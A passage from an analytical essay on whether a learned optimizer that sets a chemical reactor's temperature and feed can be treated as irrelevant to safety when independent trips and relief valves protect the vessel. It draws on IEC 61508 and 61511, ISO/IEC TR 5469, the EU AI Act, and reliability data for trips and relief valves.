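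However, their criticism does not support the claim that the optimizer is irrelevant to safety. Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They prefer designs that keep the process out of danger. In the reactor, the control layer, where the optimizer works, does part of that job.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) gives a more specific account of how backups can fall short. He identifies three mechanisms by which adding guards at nuclear sites might make them less secure, and all three have counterparts in the reactor.

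**Common failures.** An added component can introduce a fault that disables the whole system, just as an extra guard may turn out to be working for the attackers. In the reactor, a sticky by-product might block both the line to the trip's pressure sensor and the inlet of the relief valve. Assuming full independence rules this out, which concedes a lot to the irrelevance claim, because the optimizer's choice of temperature could affect how much of the by-product forms.

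People take less care when they expect someone or something else to deal with a problem. An operator may leave a high-pressure alarm to the trip, and an engineer may approve a retrained optimizer after a quick look because the trip is there. The claim that the optimizer's behavior is irrelevant to safety gives both of them an excuse, because it implies that there is no reason to spend a week reviewing the optimizer. A plant whose staff believe the claim may therefore place more demands on its safety system.

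Overcompensation means running a system harder because it seems safer. An owner who trusts the trip may let the optimizer operate closer to the limits. Training can also push the optimizer toward them. If it rewards output and penalizes only crossing a limit, the best policy is to run just inside the limit. *Process Safety, Gorillas and AI*, a post in a process-safety newsletter, describes a hypothetical controller on a refinery's crude oil unit that gains 1–2% in production this way. The controller obeys every constraint, but a sticking valve or a drifting instrument can now push the unit out of control. Koelemij fears a similar loss of margin from an attacker, though in this case nobody intends it.

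The middle reading can fail even if overcompensation cancels only part of the benefit of protection. The trip makes the reactor 100 times safer at a given demand rate. If everyone then runs the reactor so hard that demands rise tenfold, it is still about ten times safer than without the trip, but it misses its target by about a factor of ten.

Sagan's mechanisms are plausible, but their strength is uncertain. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004) shows that the results depend heavily on the assumed numbers. In Sagan's model of shirking, each extra guard subtracts 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. If each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force becomes far more effective than it ever is in Sagan's model, and never collapses. Bunn concludes that reasoning from first principles can't settle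 the matter, and suggests collecting data from mock attacks.

Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three mechanisms. Only common failures were enough on their own to make added guards reduce security. Shirking wasted effort and made the common failures worse. Overcompensation did not backfire alone, but it repeatedly returned the system to a point where common failures could do serious damage. The simulation rests on assumed relationships rather than data, so it tests whether Sagan's reasoning is consistent more than whether it is true. For the reactor, it suggests that independence removes the most dangerous of the three mechanisms.

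### Replies from high-reliability theorists and barrier engineers

High-reliability theorists answer Perrow by pointing to organizations that do dangerous work but have few serious accidents. La Porte, Consolini, Roberts and others studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids. According to Dulac and colleagues' summary of this research, these organizations prioritize both safety and performance, train people to act on the spot within a clear chain of command, learn from near misses, and keep backups for people as well as equipment. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. A plant could similarly let any operator disconnect the optimizer without asking permission, and investigate every safety-system trip as a near miss.

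This is a reasonable answer to Perrow's view that accidents are inevitable, but a poor defense of the irrelevance claim. These organizations earn their safety records by paying close attention to normal operation. La Porte and Consolini write that their members "know almost everything technical about what they are doing." The operators of a neural network that nobody can interpret could hardly say the same. Dulac and colleagues add that the organizations in these studies have slack. An aircraft carrier can send a plane around for another landing attempt, but a runaway reaction leaves no time for a second try.

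Barrier-based engineering gives the irrelevance claim better support. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes a model in which an accident happens when harmful energy reaches something vulnerable because no effective barrier stands between them. Engineers can therefore design a barrier for the energy without knowing every way it might escape. Even Dulac and colleagues accept this, observing that a ship can carry lifeboats although nobody has predicted every way it might sink.

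The relief valve is the reactor's last protection because it responds to pressure, whatever caused the runaway. In the cold reactor example, a valve sized for twice the usual amount of reactant would have saved the vessel 99 times in 100. This is probably the best reply to Leveson, but it depends on engineers having sized the valve for a state they may not have foreseen.

However, barrier engineers do not generally conclude that control is irrelevant. A SINTEF report reproduces a list of barriers for an oil and gas plant, and the first item is process control. The report also describes William Haddon's ten ordered strategies, which begin with preventing energy from building up and reducing its amount. Haddon, who popularized the energy model, argued that the more energy is involved, the earlier in the sequence the countermeasure must come. For a reactor that can run away, this means limiting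 how much unreacted material accumulates, which depends on the optimizer's setpoints.

### What each side would count as evidence

Barrier engineers would mainly count how often trips and relief valves fail their tests, and how often demands on them occur before and after an optimizer takes over. Leveson would give more weight to accidents in which every protective device met its specification, and to blind comparisons like the one at the fertilizer plant. Perrow would find accidents that a safety device helped cause most informative.

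High-reliability researchers rely on long records and on watching people at work. Roberts asks whether an organization could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. If each demand on the trip counts as one such occasion, a single reactor would need at least 100,000 years to pass this test. Dulac and colleagues prefer to compare accident rates for the same activity over the same operating time.

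These kinds of evidence are hard to weigh against one another. An accident report can prove that a route to disaster exists, but it can't show how many plants avoided it. Failure counts give a rate, but only for the kinds of failure that somebody thought to record. And nobody can directly check an estimate that a vessel bursts once in 100,000 years. Downer (2009) argues in *When Failure is an Option* that redundancy appeals to regulators partly because multiplying probabilities gives reliability figures far higher than a laboratory test could demonstrate.

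The premise about the demand rate is the easiest of the four to test, because both sides could accept the same evidence. If many similar plants recorded every trip for several years before and after installing a learned optimizer, a clear increase in trips would count against the middle reading. Finding no increase would support that reading on this premise, but would provide little evidence about rare accident sequences that neither the trip nor the relief valve can stop.

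## The conditional view in standards and regulation

Safety standards committees take a position between the two sides. Under their rules, an owner may leave a controller outside the safety system, and so avoid designing it to the safety standard, if the owner can show that certain conditions hold. This resembles the weak reading of the irrelevance claim, except that the committees specify the conditions, most of which concern the controller.

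### Four conditions in IEC 61508

Clause 7.5.2.4 in the first part of IEC 61508 applies to a control system whose failures place demands on a safety system. Omron, an automation supplier, reproduces the IEC's own summary of the clause on a support page. An owner who does not want to treat the control system as safety-related has to:

- allow for a dangerous failure rate higher than 10⁻⁵ per hour, the worst rate that the standard accepts for a safety-related system
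- demonstrate adequately that the control system achieves the rate allowed for
- determine all of its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes
- keep it separate from, and independent of, every safety-related system

The claim that the controller's behavior is irrelevant to safety relies on separation, which the reactor is assumed to have. The other three conditions would still apply, and an owner can't meet them without studying the controller.

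An owner who fails to meet the conditions has to treat the control system as safety-related and build it to the standard. This is expensive for ordinary control software and hardly possible for a learned optimizer, since Lundteigen reports that the current edition does not permit artificial intelligence in safety functions. The owner would have to restrict the optimizer until it met the conditions, or remove it.

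Listing the failure modes may be easier than it sounds, because the reactor's optimizer has only two outputs and an engineer can work through them without examining the neural network. Each setpoint can be too high, too low, stuck at an old value or changing too fast, and both can be wrong at once. The cold reactor that accumulates unreacted material combines a low temperature with a normal feed. A team working through the list would reach this case, but they would also have to recognize that a low temperature can be dangerous. Sequences of setpoints are harder to list, because an optimizer that changes them every few minutes can take the reactor along an enormous number of paths, and some are dangerous only because of what an earlier setpoint left in the vessel.

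Demonstrating the failure rate is the difficult condition, because failure rates suit parts that wear out and a neural network doesn't wear out. Unless it keeps learning or chooses partly at random, it gives the same setpoint whenever it receives the same data. A bad setpoint is therefore what the standards call a systematic failure, which has a definite cause and recurs until someone changes the design or how people use it. How often it happens depends on how often the plant reaches a state that the network handles badly. The owner of a learned optimizer still has to provide a failure rate, although the committee accepts, in a note to the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 (reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards), that engineers can assess many systematic causes only qualitatively.

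### The limits in IEC 61511

The freely available text of IEC 61511 is the 2003 edition, which the committee revised in 2016. Ed Marszal, president of Kenexis and a contributor to the American committee on the standard since 1994, reads the newer clauses aloud in his company's podcast. The limits on ordinary control changed little in the revision.

| Subject | 2003 edition | 2016 edition |
| --- | --- | --- |
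| Dangerous failures of the control system | Engineers may not assume a rate better than 10⁻⁵ per hour | Same figure, as an average frequency of failures that start an accident sequence |
| Risk reduction credited to the control system | Below 10 | 10 or less |
| Control functions that may appear in one accident sequence | No number given | Two, including any that started the sequence |
| Record of the hazard assessment | Clear and traceable | Clear and traceable |

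A rate of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour is 0.0876 failures over the 8,760 hours in a year, which most companies round to the 0.1 a year in the reactor's design.

This figure limits what an engineer may claim for a controller; it does not measure how well controllers perform. If a controller causes trouble every year, the engineer has to use a rate of one a year, and the clause does not reduce that to 0.1.

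Marszal thinks a failure rate of 0.1 a year is very pessimistic for an ordinary control loop. At that rate, a small plant with 100 loops would have ten such failures a year, and he doubts that plants see anything like it. He still defends the limit. It coincides with the lower boundary of safety integrity level 1 for equipment that works continuously, so an engineer who claims better performance is claiming to have a safety-grade controller without having built one. He also points out that people can generally change ordinary control loops without management of change, the formal review plants use for modifications. Someone might leave a loop in manual mode, for instance, and hardware statistics would not show it.

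The pessimistic figure of 0.1 failures a year leaves less room for a learned optimizer than it might seem. Control hardware rarely breaks, but the gap between its real failure rate and 0.1 a year is there partly to absorb changes that people make. Retraining is such a change, and it can alter the controller's response in every state of the plant at once. The ordinary loops beneath the optimizer can also fail on their own. If an analyst entered the optimizer as a separate initiating event with its own frequency of 0.1 a year, the reactor would have 0.2 demands a year, and its design has no margin for that.

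The cap of 10 limits the credit an engineer can take for good control. Kenexis illustrates it with a fired heater, where burning gas heats a liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst, so a trip shuts off the gas. Restarting takes a long time because operators must purge and relight the firebox. Many companies therefore delay the trip and program the control system to turn the flame down to a minimum first. Turning down the flame improves safety, and the engineer may count it as a protection layer, but only after documenting and testing it. Even then, it can reduce the calculated accident frequency by at most a factor of 10.

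The same limits apply to an owner who argues that a learned optimizer makes the plant safer, an argument that Imubit's statement about fewer demands suggests. The owner cannot enter a control failure rate below 0.0876 a year, however smoothly the reactor runs. The owner could try to credit the optimizer as a protection layer instead, but the cap of 10 would apply. Marszal also advises against crediting a control loop as protection in a sequence that the loop itself started.

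IEC 61511 also requires engineers to record their assumptions. The trip's specification must give the demand sources and rates, and the hazard assessment must describe probable demand rates, equipment failure rates and any credit for operational constraints or human intervention. For the reactor, an entry might give 0.1 demands a year from loss of temperature control, assuming that the optimizer can choose only setpoints between 75 °C and 82 °C. An engineer who later wants to extend the range down to 60 °C can see from this entry that the analysis would no longer cover the plant, whereas without it the change would look like routine tuning.

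### What evidence could support 0.09 a year

IEC 61508 accepts evidence of reliability from operating experience in a similar application, a reliability analysis that follows a recognized procedure, or an industry database of generic equipment. These databases cover parts such as transmitters and valves, so they are little help with a network trained for one reactor.

Operating experience would be the most convincing, but it takes a long time to gather. If the optimizer causes demands at random at a steady rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.0876 a year, the owner needs that chance to fall to 5%, which happens at

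T = 3.0 / 0.0876 ≈ 34 years

without a single demand. At 70% confidence it would still take about 14 years. The longest record so far, at ENEOS Materials, is a little over four.

An owner with 34 similar reactors could collect the same experience in one year if they all ran the same optimizer. But if engineers retrained the optimizer every month and treated each version as a new controller, they would need about 410 reactors to gather 34 years of experience with each one before the next replaced it.

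That may be too strict. The accident calculation needs the average rate over the plant's life, so the owner could treat the retraining procedure as the thing under test and pool the experience of all the versions it produces. This seems reasonable if the procedure, the kind of data and the checks before release stay the same. It becomes doubtful when engineers change the reward, the network or the plant, which are common reasons for retraining.

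Simulation is faster, because a computer can run 34 years of reactor operation overnight and engineers can repeat this for every version. But the result applies to the simulated reactor. If the optimizer was trained in the same simulator, an error in its model of the cooling jacket would distort both the training and the test. Simulation can probably show that a new version behaves worse than the old one, but it is much weaker evidence that the real rate is below 0.0876 a year.

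A better approach is to reduce what the owner has to show by putting fixed limits on the setpoints, in conventional control logic that the optimizer cannot change. Suppose the optimizer sends a dangerous setpoint once a year. If the limits work at least nine times in ten, the engineer can credit them with the maximum factor of 10, which gives 0.1 demands a year. To support a rate of one dangerous setpoint a year at 95% confidence, the owner needs only three years without one. The owner could also use the log of blocked setpoints to detect a bad version before it caused a demand.

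This uses up the allowance in the 2016 edition, because the optimizer and the limits are already two control functions in the same accident sequence. The owner could not also take credit for, say, an automatic feed cut in the control system. The limits stop only setpoints that are dangerous in themselves, so the optimizer can still run the reactor near the top of the permitted range, where a cooling fault is more likely to lead to a trip. Someone has to estimate that effect separately.

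### The usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The clauses above apply to any controller, but ISO and IEC addressed learned ones more directly in TR 5469, their 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces its text unchanged. The report classifies uses of AI by their relation to a safety function. A technical report sets no binding requirements, and the committee offers this classification only as an example, but it's the closest there is to an official view of where the optimizer belongs.

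| Usage level | Role of the AI | May it learn during operation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Works inside a safety-related system | No |
| B | Helps engineers develop a safety-related system, but has no role once it is running | No |
| C | Has no part in a safety function, but can affect one indirectly | No |
| D | Has no part in a safety function and no effect on one, because of sufficient segregation and behavior control | Yes |

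The reactor's optimizer is not inside the trip, and nobody used it to design the trip, which leaves Levels C and D.

A defender of the irrelevance claim would choose Level D, because the trip works the same way whatever the optimizer does. The committee gives a sandbox or a hypervisor as examples of Level D. Both are software that keeps programs on one computer from interfering with each other, and separate hardware surely isolates the trip at least as well.

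However, the committee's example for Level C is an AI technique that "increases or decreases the demand rate placed on a safety system." An extra demand doesn't alter the trip's sensors, logic or valves, so the committee must count a change in how often the trip has to act as an indirect effect. Level D also requires behavior control, not just segregation, and separate hardware doesn't control which setpoints the optimizer chooses.

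A setpoint-writing optimizer therefore belongs in Level C unless its owner can show that it does not change the demand rate. Fixed limits on the setpoints could in principle ensure this, but they would have to be so tight that no sequence of permitted setpoints made a demand more likely than before. For a reactor that used to run at 80 °C, that might mean a range of a degree or so, which leaves the optimizer little room to improve anything. An optimizer that makes demands rarer also falls under Level C, since the example covers decreases.

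The committee complicates this in a note, where it wrote that Level C includes AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the level of acceptable risk. The reactor's optimizer fits the example but not the note, because its failure could push the accident frequency past the target. On a narrow reading of the note, such an optimizer would have no level. The more natural reading is that the note describes some of the systems in Level C, and that an optimizer whose failure matters more than theirs deserves at least as much scrutiny.

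At Level D, the optimizer may keep learning while it runs the plant, but at Level C it must be trained beforehand. TR 5469 also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I with existing safety standards, and Class II with existing standards plus additional methods. The committee knew of no adequate methods for Class III in 2024, and it considers deep learning models more likely to be in Class II or III. The class makes no difference at Level D, but at Level C the owner of a Class III optimizer has no recognized way to show that the risk is low enough. Owners therefore have a strong incentive to claim Level D, so a reviewer should ask them what controls the optimizer's behavior as well as what separates it from the trip.

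The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification still in preparation, with three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. A joint working group of AI experts and functional-safety experts is writing it, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* published by BSI, the British standards body. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. The comment period for a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project page for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, but a committee draft is still some way from publication. ISO plans for Part 1 to cover safety functions without AI that protect a system with AI, which is the reactor's arrangement. If the committee keeps Level C and its demand-rate example, owners will find it harder to dismiss them as an illustration.

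### The EU's definition of a safety component

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" AI systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk by being a "safety component." *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition of "safety component" and took effect on 27 July 2026.

A component can qualify by its purpose or by the consequences of its failure. It qualifies by purpose if it fulfils a safety function, which the amendment defines as being intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. The preamble excludes systems intended solely for performance optimization, so the reactor's optimizer does not qualify by purpose.

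A component also qualifies if its failure or malfunctioning endangers health and safety. This test is unchanged from the original definition, which the Austrian regulator RTR quotes. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the test can cover systems that seem at first unrelated to safety.

Applying this definition to the reactor does not settle the irrelevance claim, because the definition does not specify how much danger is enough to meet it. A defender of the claim would argue that the optimizer's failure endangers nobody because the trip and the relief valve protect against it. An opponent would answer that each extra demand carries a 0.0001 chance of a burst vessel.

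In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, the European Commission leans toward the defender's view on critical infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that the draft excludes from the high-risk category AI that optimizes performance, efficiency or cost without directly protecting the infrastructure. One example is a system that predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance. The Commission notes that this system does not directly control safety functions and that existing safety systems "remain independently operational." Another is a system that forecasts energy demand for an electricity grid, where the operator handles the core safety functions separately.

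The reasoning is similar to the irrelevance claim, but these cases are easier because the pipeline tool only tells people when to do maintenance and the grid tool only makes forecasts. Neither changes a setpoint, so neither can directly cause a demand on the safety system, as the reactor's optimizer can. The road-traffic examples in McCann FitzGerald's summary suggest that this difference matters. A system that gives insights into traffic flow without directly changing anything is excluded, while one that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk. The Commission's stated reason is that the traffic-light system directly protects physical integrity, so the examples do not settle how to classify an optimizer whose only purpose is profit.

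The reactor would fall outside this category anyway, because the category covers critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The draft guidelines also require the operator to be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same optimizer could therefore be treated differently in law at a gas supplier and at a chemical works, even if both plants had identical trips.

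A component can also be high-risk as part of a regulated product that requires a third-party conformity assessment. Mondaq, a legal news service, reports that under the draft guidelines only the AI Act's own definition of a safety component counts for this purpose, regardless of any definition in the law covering the product. The reactor vessel is pressure equipment, which is one of the regulated products. But an optimizer added to the control system years later is not obviously a component of the vessel.

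Machinery was in the same group until July 2026, when the European Union moved AI in machinery largely under the separate Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add AI requirements to that regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. This change matters more for a compressor sold with a learned controller than for a chemical reactor.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The *Critical Infrastructure* page of the European Commission's AI Act help desk still refers readers to draft guidelines.

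Whether the optimizer is classified as high-risk determines which legal duties apply, not whether the reactor meets its target frequency. IEC 61511 still calls for a record of the assumed demand rate, and the actual rate can rise whether or not the optimizer is a "safety component."

### Guidance from British and North American regulators

Regulators in Britain and North America have mostly issued guidance so far. HSE expects employers to assess the risks of any use of AI that affects health and safety, and it makes no general exception for plants with separate protection. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers computers that run physical equipment. The document advises operators to keep people overseeing the AI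 and to build in fail-safes, so an owner following it would want both the trip and someone watching the optimizer.

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States address the question more directly in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They consider both the consequences of an AI system's failure and how autonomously it acts. The reactor's trip and relief valve reduce the consequences of a bad setpoint but not the optimizer's autonomy. Under this approach, an optimizer that writes its own setpoints would need more scrutiny than one like Evonik's, whose advice operators can accept or reject, even if both plants had the same protection.

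## How reliable trips and relief valves are

The reactor's design allows the trip and the relief valve one failure each in 100 demands. If those figures are far too optimistic, the middle reading does not hold, regardless of how the optimizer behaves. The trip's figure comes from a short formula, and thousands of valve tests provide a rough check on both figures.

### The formula for one trip

Suppose technicians have just tested the trip and found it in working order. Hidden faults appear at a rate λ, so the chance that one has disabled the trip by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt while it is small. A demand may come at any moment before the next test, so the useful figure is the average over the test interval τ:

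average probability of failure on demand = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

With 0.02 faults a year and a yearly test, this gives 0.01. Without the approximation it would be 0.0099.

The trip is most reliable just after a test, and the chance that it has failed rises to 0.02 just before the next one. The average is therefore right only if demands come evenly through the year. If technicians test the trip every spring and the cooling jacket fouls over the following months, more of the demands will probably come late in the interval, and the chance that the trip has failed when it is needed could be up to twice the average.

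### Adding a second trip

Now give the reactor a second trip of the same design, and assume that either one can stop a runaway alone. The chance that both have failed by time t is (λt)², and the average over the interval is

λ²τ²/3 = 0.00013

Squaring the average of 0.01 would give 0.0001, but the true figure is a third higher because both trips are most likely to have failed at the same time, just before the test. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, warn against combining averages in this way. The reactor calculation does so when it multiplies 0.01 for the trip by 0.01 for the relief valve. If technicians test both on the same day each year, the vessel bursts about a third more often than calculated. That difference is small compared with the method's imprecision, and testing the two six months apart would more than cancel it.

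Shared failures matter much more. Two identical trips tend to fail for the same reasons. For example, the same deposit can block both sensor lines, or the same technician can miscalibrate both sensors. At the Salem nuclear plant in 1983, two identical breakers that should have shut down the reactor failed together. Assuming that the chemical reactor's layers are fully independent does not rule out such failures, because two identical trips would normally count as one layer.

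Engineers usually represent shared failures, or common-cause failures, with a factor β, the share of failures that disable both trips at once:

((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

If β is 10%, the first term is 0.00011 and the second is 0.001, so the total is 0.0011.

| Arrangement | Probability of failure on demand | Improvement over one trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One trip | 0.01 | – |
| Two trips, no shared failures | 0.00013 | 75 times |
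| Two trips, 10% of failures shared | 0.0011 | 9 times |
| Three trips, 10% of failures shared by all | 0.0010 | 10 times |

A third identical trip adds almost no protection, since shared failures already make up nine tenths of the remaining probability of failure. A second trip that measured temperature instead of pressure and used another manufacturer's valve would probably do better. The relief valve is valuable for the same reason, because its spring shares few causes of failure with a logic solver.

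### Faults that the test misses

The formula also assumes that each test finds every hidden fault, but real tests rarely do. If technicians simulate a high-pressure signal electronically, for example, they test the logic and the valves but would not discover a blocked line between the vessel and the sensor.

Suppose the yearly test can find 90% of the faults, and the other 10% stay until someone replaces the equipment after 20 years. With c for the share that the test can find and T for the time until replacement, the average becomes

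cλτ/2 + (1 − c)λT/2 = 0.009 + 0.02 = 0.029

The trip is then almost three times worse than its design figure, even though no test has been skipped. Testing every three months would lower the figure only from 0.029 to 0.022, because the extra tests would miss the same faults as the current ones.

Brissaud and Oliveira calculated the combined effect of this and the other inputs. In their favorable case, half-yearly tests find 90% of the hidden faults, and 5% of those faults are common to all channels (the duplicated parts, such as valves). In their unfavorable case, the failure rate is five times higher, more of the faults escape automatic diagnostics, yearly tests find only 70% of the hidden ones, and 10% are common to all channels.

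| Case, averaged over eight years | One channel | Two channels, either sufficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favorable | 0.0074 | 0.00043 |
| Unfavorable | 0.124 | 0.028 |

The second channel makes the system 17 times better in the favorable case but only about four times better in the unfavorable one. So redundancy helps least where the equipment and tests are poor, which is where an owner needs it most. Brissaud and Oliveira also compared four calculation methods and found that the results differed by less than 30%, so an owner who wants a trustworthy figure should probably spend the effort on the inputs rather than the choice of method.

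### Faults that were there from the start

Both formulas assume that equipment starts out working and fails later, but a systematic fault, such as a wrong setting or a mistaken specification, can be present from the first day.

The reactor's trip has to act by 88 °C for the emergency coolant to work. Suppose an engineer used the wrong cooling data and chose a pressure setting that corresponds to 92 °C. The trip would pass its test every year, because technicians check it against the pressure on its data sheet, which is the engineer's setting. In a real runaway it would act at 92 °C, too late for the coolant to work.

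This kind of fault has no sensible λ, and testing more often does not help. A second identical trip would have the same wrong setting. If one trip in 100 had such a fault (an invented figure), the probability of failure would rise from 0.01 to about 0.02 for a single trip. For a pair, it would rise from 0.0011 to about 0.011, which would cancel nearly all of the second trip's benefit.

According to Lundteigen, the standards aim to make the effect of systematic faults negligible. It is hard to measure how well the standards succeed, so 0.01 is best read as the failure probability of a correctly specified and set trip.

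### Shutdown and blowdown valves offshore

Some of the best public data come from Norway, where offshore operators report their tests of safety equipment to the regulator, Havtil, every year. Havtil's main report on risk levels, *Hovedrapport 2025 Utviklingstrekk norsk sokkel* (2026), lists the number of tests and failures since 2002. Two of the valve types resemble the valves in the reactor's trip. A riser shutdown valve closes off the pipeline between a platform and the seabed, much as the trip stops the feed. A blowdown valve has to open, as the emergency coolant valve does, but it releases gas from the process equipment.

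Havtil's *Krav til selskapenes rapportering av ytelse av barrierer* (2018) defines what counts as a failure. Operators must report a valve's first closing test, which matters because a sticking valve may move freely once someone has forced it. Tests of shutdown and blowdown valves start with the signal from the logic, so they don't cover the sensors.

| Valve | Failure means that the valve | Tests in 2025 | Failures | Overall share | Mean across facilities | Industry norm |
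| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riser shutdown | closes too slowly or leaks too much | 1,316 | 10 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 1% |
| Blowdown | opens too slowly | 3,279 | 36 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1% |
| Relief | has not opened at 120% of its set pressure, or at a 50-bar limit if that is lower | 5,028 | 111 | 2.2% | 2.5% | 4% |

The overall share pools all tests, so facilities that test a lot dominate it. The mean, which Havtil (2026) uses in its English summary, gives every facility equal weight, so one failure at a facility with few valves can move it noticeably.

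These percentages are the share of valves that fail when tested, which is higher than the average probability of failure on demand. Each test comes at the end of an interval, when a hidden fault is most likely. If faults build up steadily, that average is half the share that fails the test. The reactor's trip, with an average probability of failure on demand of 0.01, should therefore fail about 2% of its yearly tests.

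The Norwegian figures are close to that. If the trip needs its feed valve to close and its coolant valve to open, the two overall shares add up to 1.9% and the two means to 3.0%. The comparison is rough because operators test at different intervals and ten failures is a small number, but it gives no reason to think the reactor's figure is far too optimistic.

Leaving out the sensors probably makes little difference. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) works through an example trip using the kind of failure rates that designers assume. It gives each valve 1.5 failures per million hours and a yearly test, so 1.3% of tests should fail and the average probability that a valve fails when needed is 0.0066. That probability is about 0.0009 for each sensor, even with four years between tests, and 0.00056 for the logic solver. On these assumptions, the valves are by far the least reliable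 part of a trip. The assumed 1.3% falls between the overall share and the mean for riser shutdown valves.

Results for individual facilities are less reassuring than the industry average. In 2025, 20 of the 65 facilities that tested blowdown valves were above the 1% norm, and 43 had an average above it since 2005. Havtil says the industry relaxed this norm from 0.5% to 1% in 2016. An owner who relies on the industry average may have a plant that does much worse.

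The owner's own records would not settle the matter quickly either. A trip with a 2% failure rate has a 67% chance of passing 20 yearly tests in a row, and one with a 6% failure rate has a 29% chance. Twenty years of clean tests would therefore be only weak evidence that the trip is as good as its design figure.

### Relief valves at sea and on the bench

Relief valves have the largest test record. Norwegian operators reported about 210,000 tests between 2004 and 2025, with 5,676 failures, or 2.7%. The 2025 share of 2.2% implies an average failure probability of about 0.011, which is close to the reactor's 0.01 and suggests that the older textbook value of 0.001 is too low.

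However, a relief valve that opens late may still save the vessel. Under the Norwegian definition, a valve has failed if it has not opened at 120% of its set pressure, but a sound vessel should survive pressures well above that. Havtil also notes that not all operators define relief valve failures the same way.

The measured failure rate of relief valves depends heavily on the definition of failure. *Investigation of Adhesion Formation in New Stainless Steel Trim Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valves* (Bukowski, Gross and Goble, 2013) analyzes bench tests of 1,000 new, uninstalled valves at the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility. In 462 of them, the steel disc had stuck measurably to its seat. The bond was usually weak, but 17 valves stayed shut until at least 1.2 times the set pressure, eight until at least 1.3 times and four until at least 1.5 times. The paper treats 1.3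 as a failed test and 1.5 as a failure to open. A threshold of 1.2 would give about four times as many failures as 1.5.

It is far from certain that offshore valves follow the same pattern. If they do, the average probability that a valve fails to open even at 1.5 times its set pressure is closer to 0.003 than to 0.011, and the reactor's value of 0.01 is reasonable and perhaps cautious.

The same tests reveal a problem that the simple formula misses, because some valves were stuck before they ever entered service. Bukowski and colleagues add a term p₀ for the chance that a valve is already stuck when technicians install it:

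p₀ + (1 − p₀)λτ/2

All four valves that stuck shut at 1.5 times their set pressure were small, low-pressure models. That group had 509 valves, so its p₀ was about 0.008. *Effects of Seat Width on Development of Adhesions* (Bukowski, Gross and colleagues, 2015) traced the sticking to valves with wider seats. In a revised data set, four failures came from just 251 such valves, a rate of 1.6% (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 3%).

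If an owner installed a new small valve with p₀ = 0.008 without testing it, the valve's failure probability would be about 0.018 instead of 0.01. Savannah River avoids this by testing every new valve before installation. The reactor's valve would probably be larger, and none of the larger valves stuck badly, but there were only 68 of them. *Analysis of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valve Proof Test Data* (2018) reports that some valves are also already stuck shut when they return to service after maintenance.

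Valves that have been in service can stick for more ordinary reasons. Gross and Harris (2006), in *Extending Pressure Relief Valve Inspection Intervals by Using Statistical Analysis*, examined tests of used valves at the same site. Of the 319 valves in their main analysis, 90% opened below 1.09 times their set pressure. The worst needed 2.4 times its set pressure, then opened normally when technicians repeated the test. From roughly 420 results, Gross and Harris set aside four valves that had needed more than 1.5 times their set pressure and had a known cause of failure. The causes they list include rust, debris, sticky deposits and insect nests.

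Gross and Harris also found that time in service made little difference. The average opening pressure rose by 0.06% of the set pressure a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though it rose faster in some valves with soft seats. This finding fits poorly with the formula, in which doubling the interval doubles the probability of failure.

The Norwegian data show something similar. Operators reported less than half as many relief valve tests in 2025 as in 2016, partly because they had adjusted how often they test, but the share of failures rose only from 1.9% to 2.2%. They may have tested their best valves less often. A steady average opening pressure is also weak evidence about the rare valve that sticks completely. But if many failures are present from the start, or come suddenly from something like an insect nest, more frequent testing will help less than the formula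 predicts.

### How much reliability an owner can buy

This evidence gives some support to the case for independent protection. Even at a failure rate of 3%, one layer works on 97 out of 100 demands, and the reactor has two layers. If that is not enough, the owner can buy more protection without learning anything about the optimizer.

The obvious improvement is to add a second trip. If 10% of trip failures disable both trips, the second one reduces the frequency of a burst vessel from 0.00001 to about 0.0000011 a year. The owner could then tolerate an optimizer that caused nine times as many demands as the design assumed.

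Imperfect tests shrink that margin. If a yearly test finds 90% of the faults and the trips are replaced every 20 years, the pair has a failure probability of about 0.0037. With a failure probability of 0.011 for the relief valve, the vessel bursts about 0.000004 times a year. That is still better than the target, but demands could now rise only to two and a half times their assumed rate, instead of nine times, before the vessel missed it, and a shared systematic fault could eliminate even that margin.

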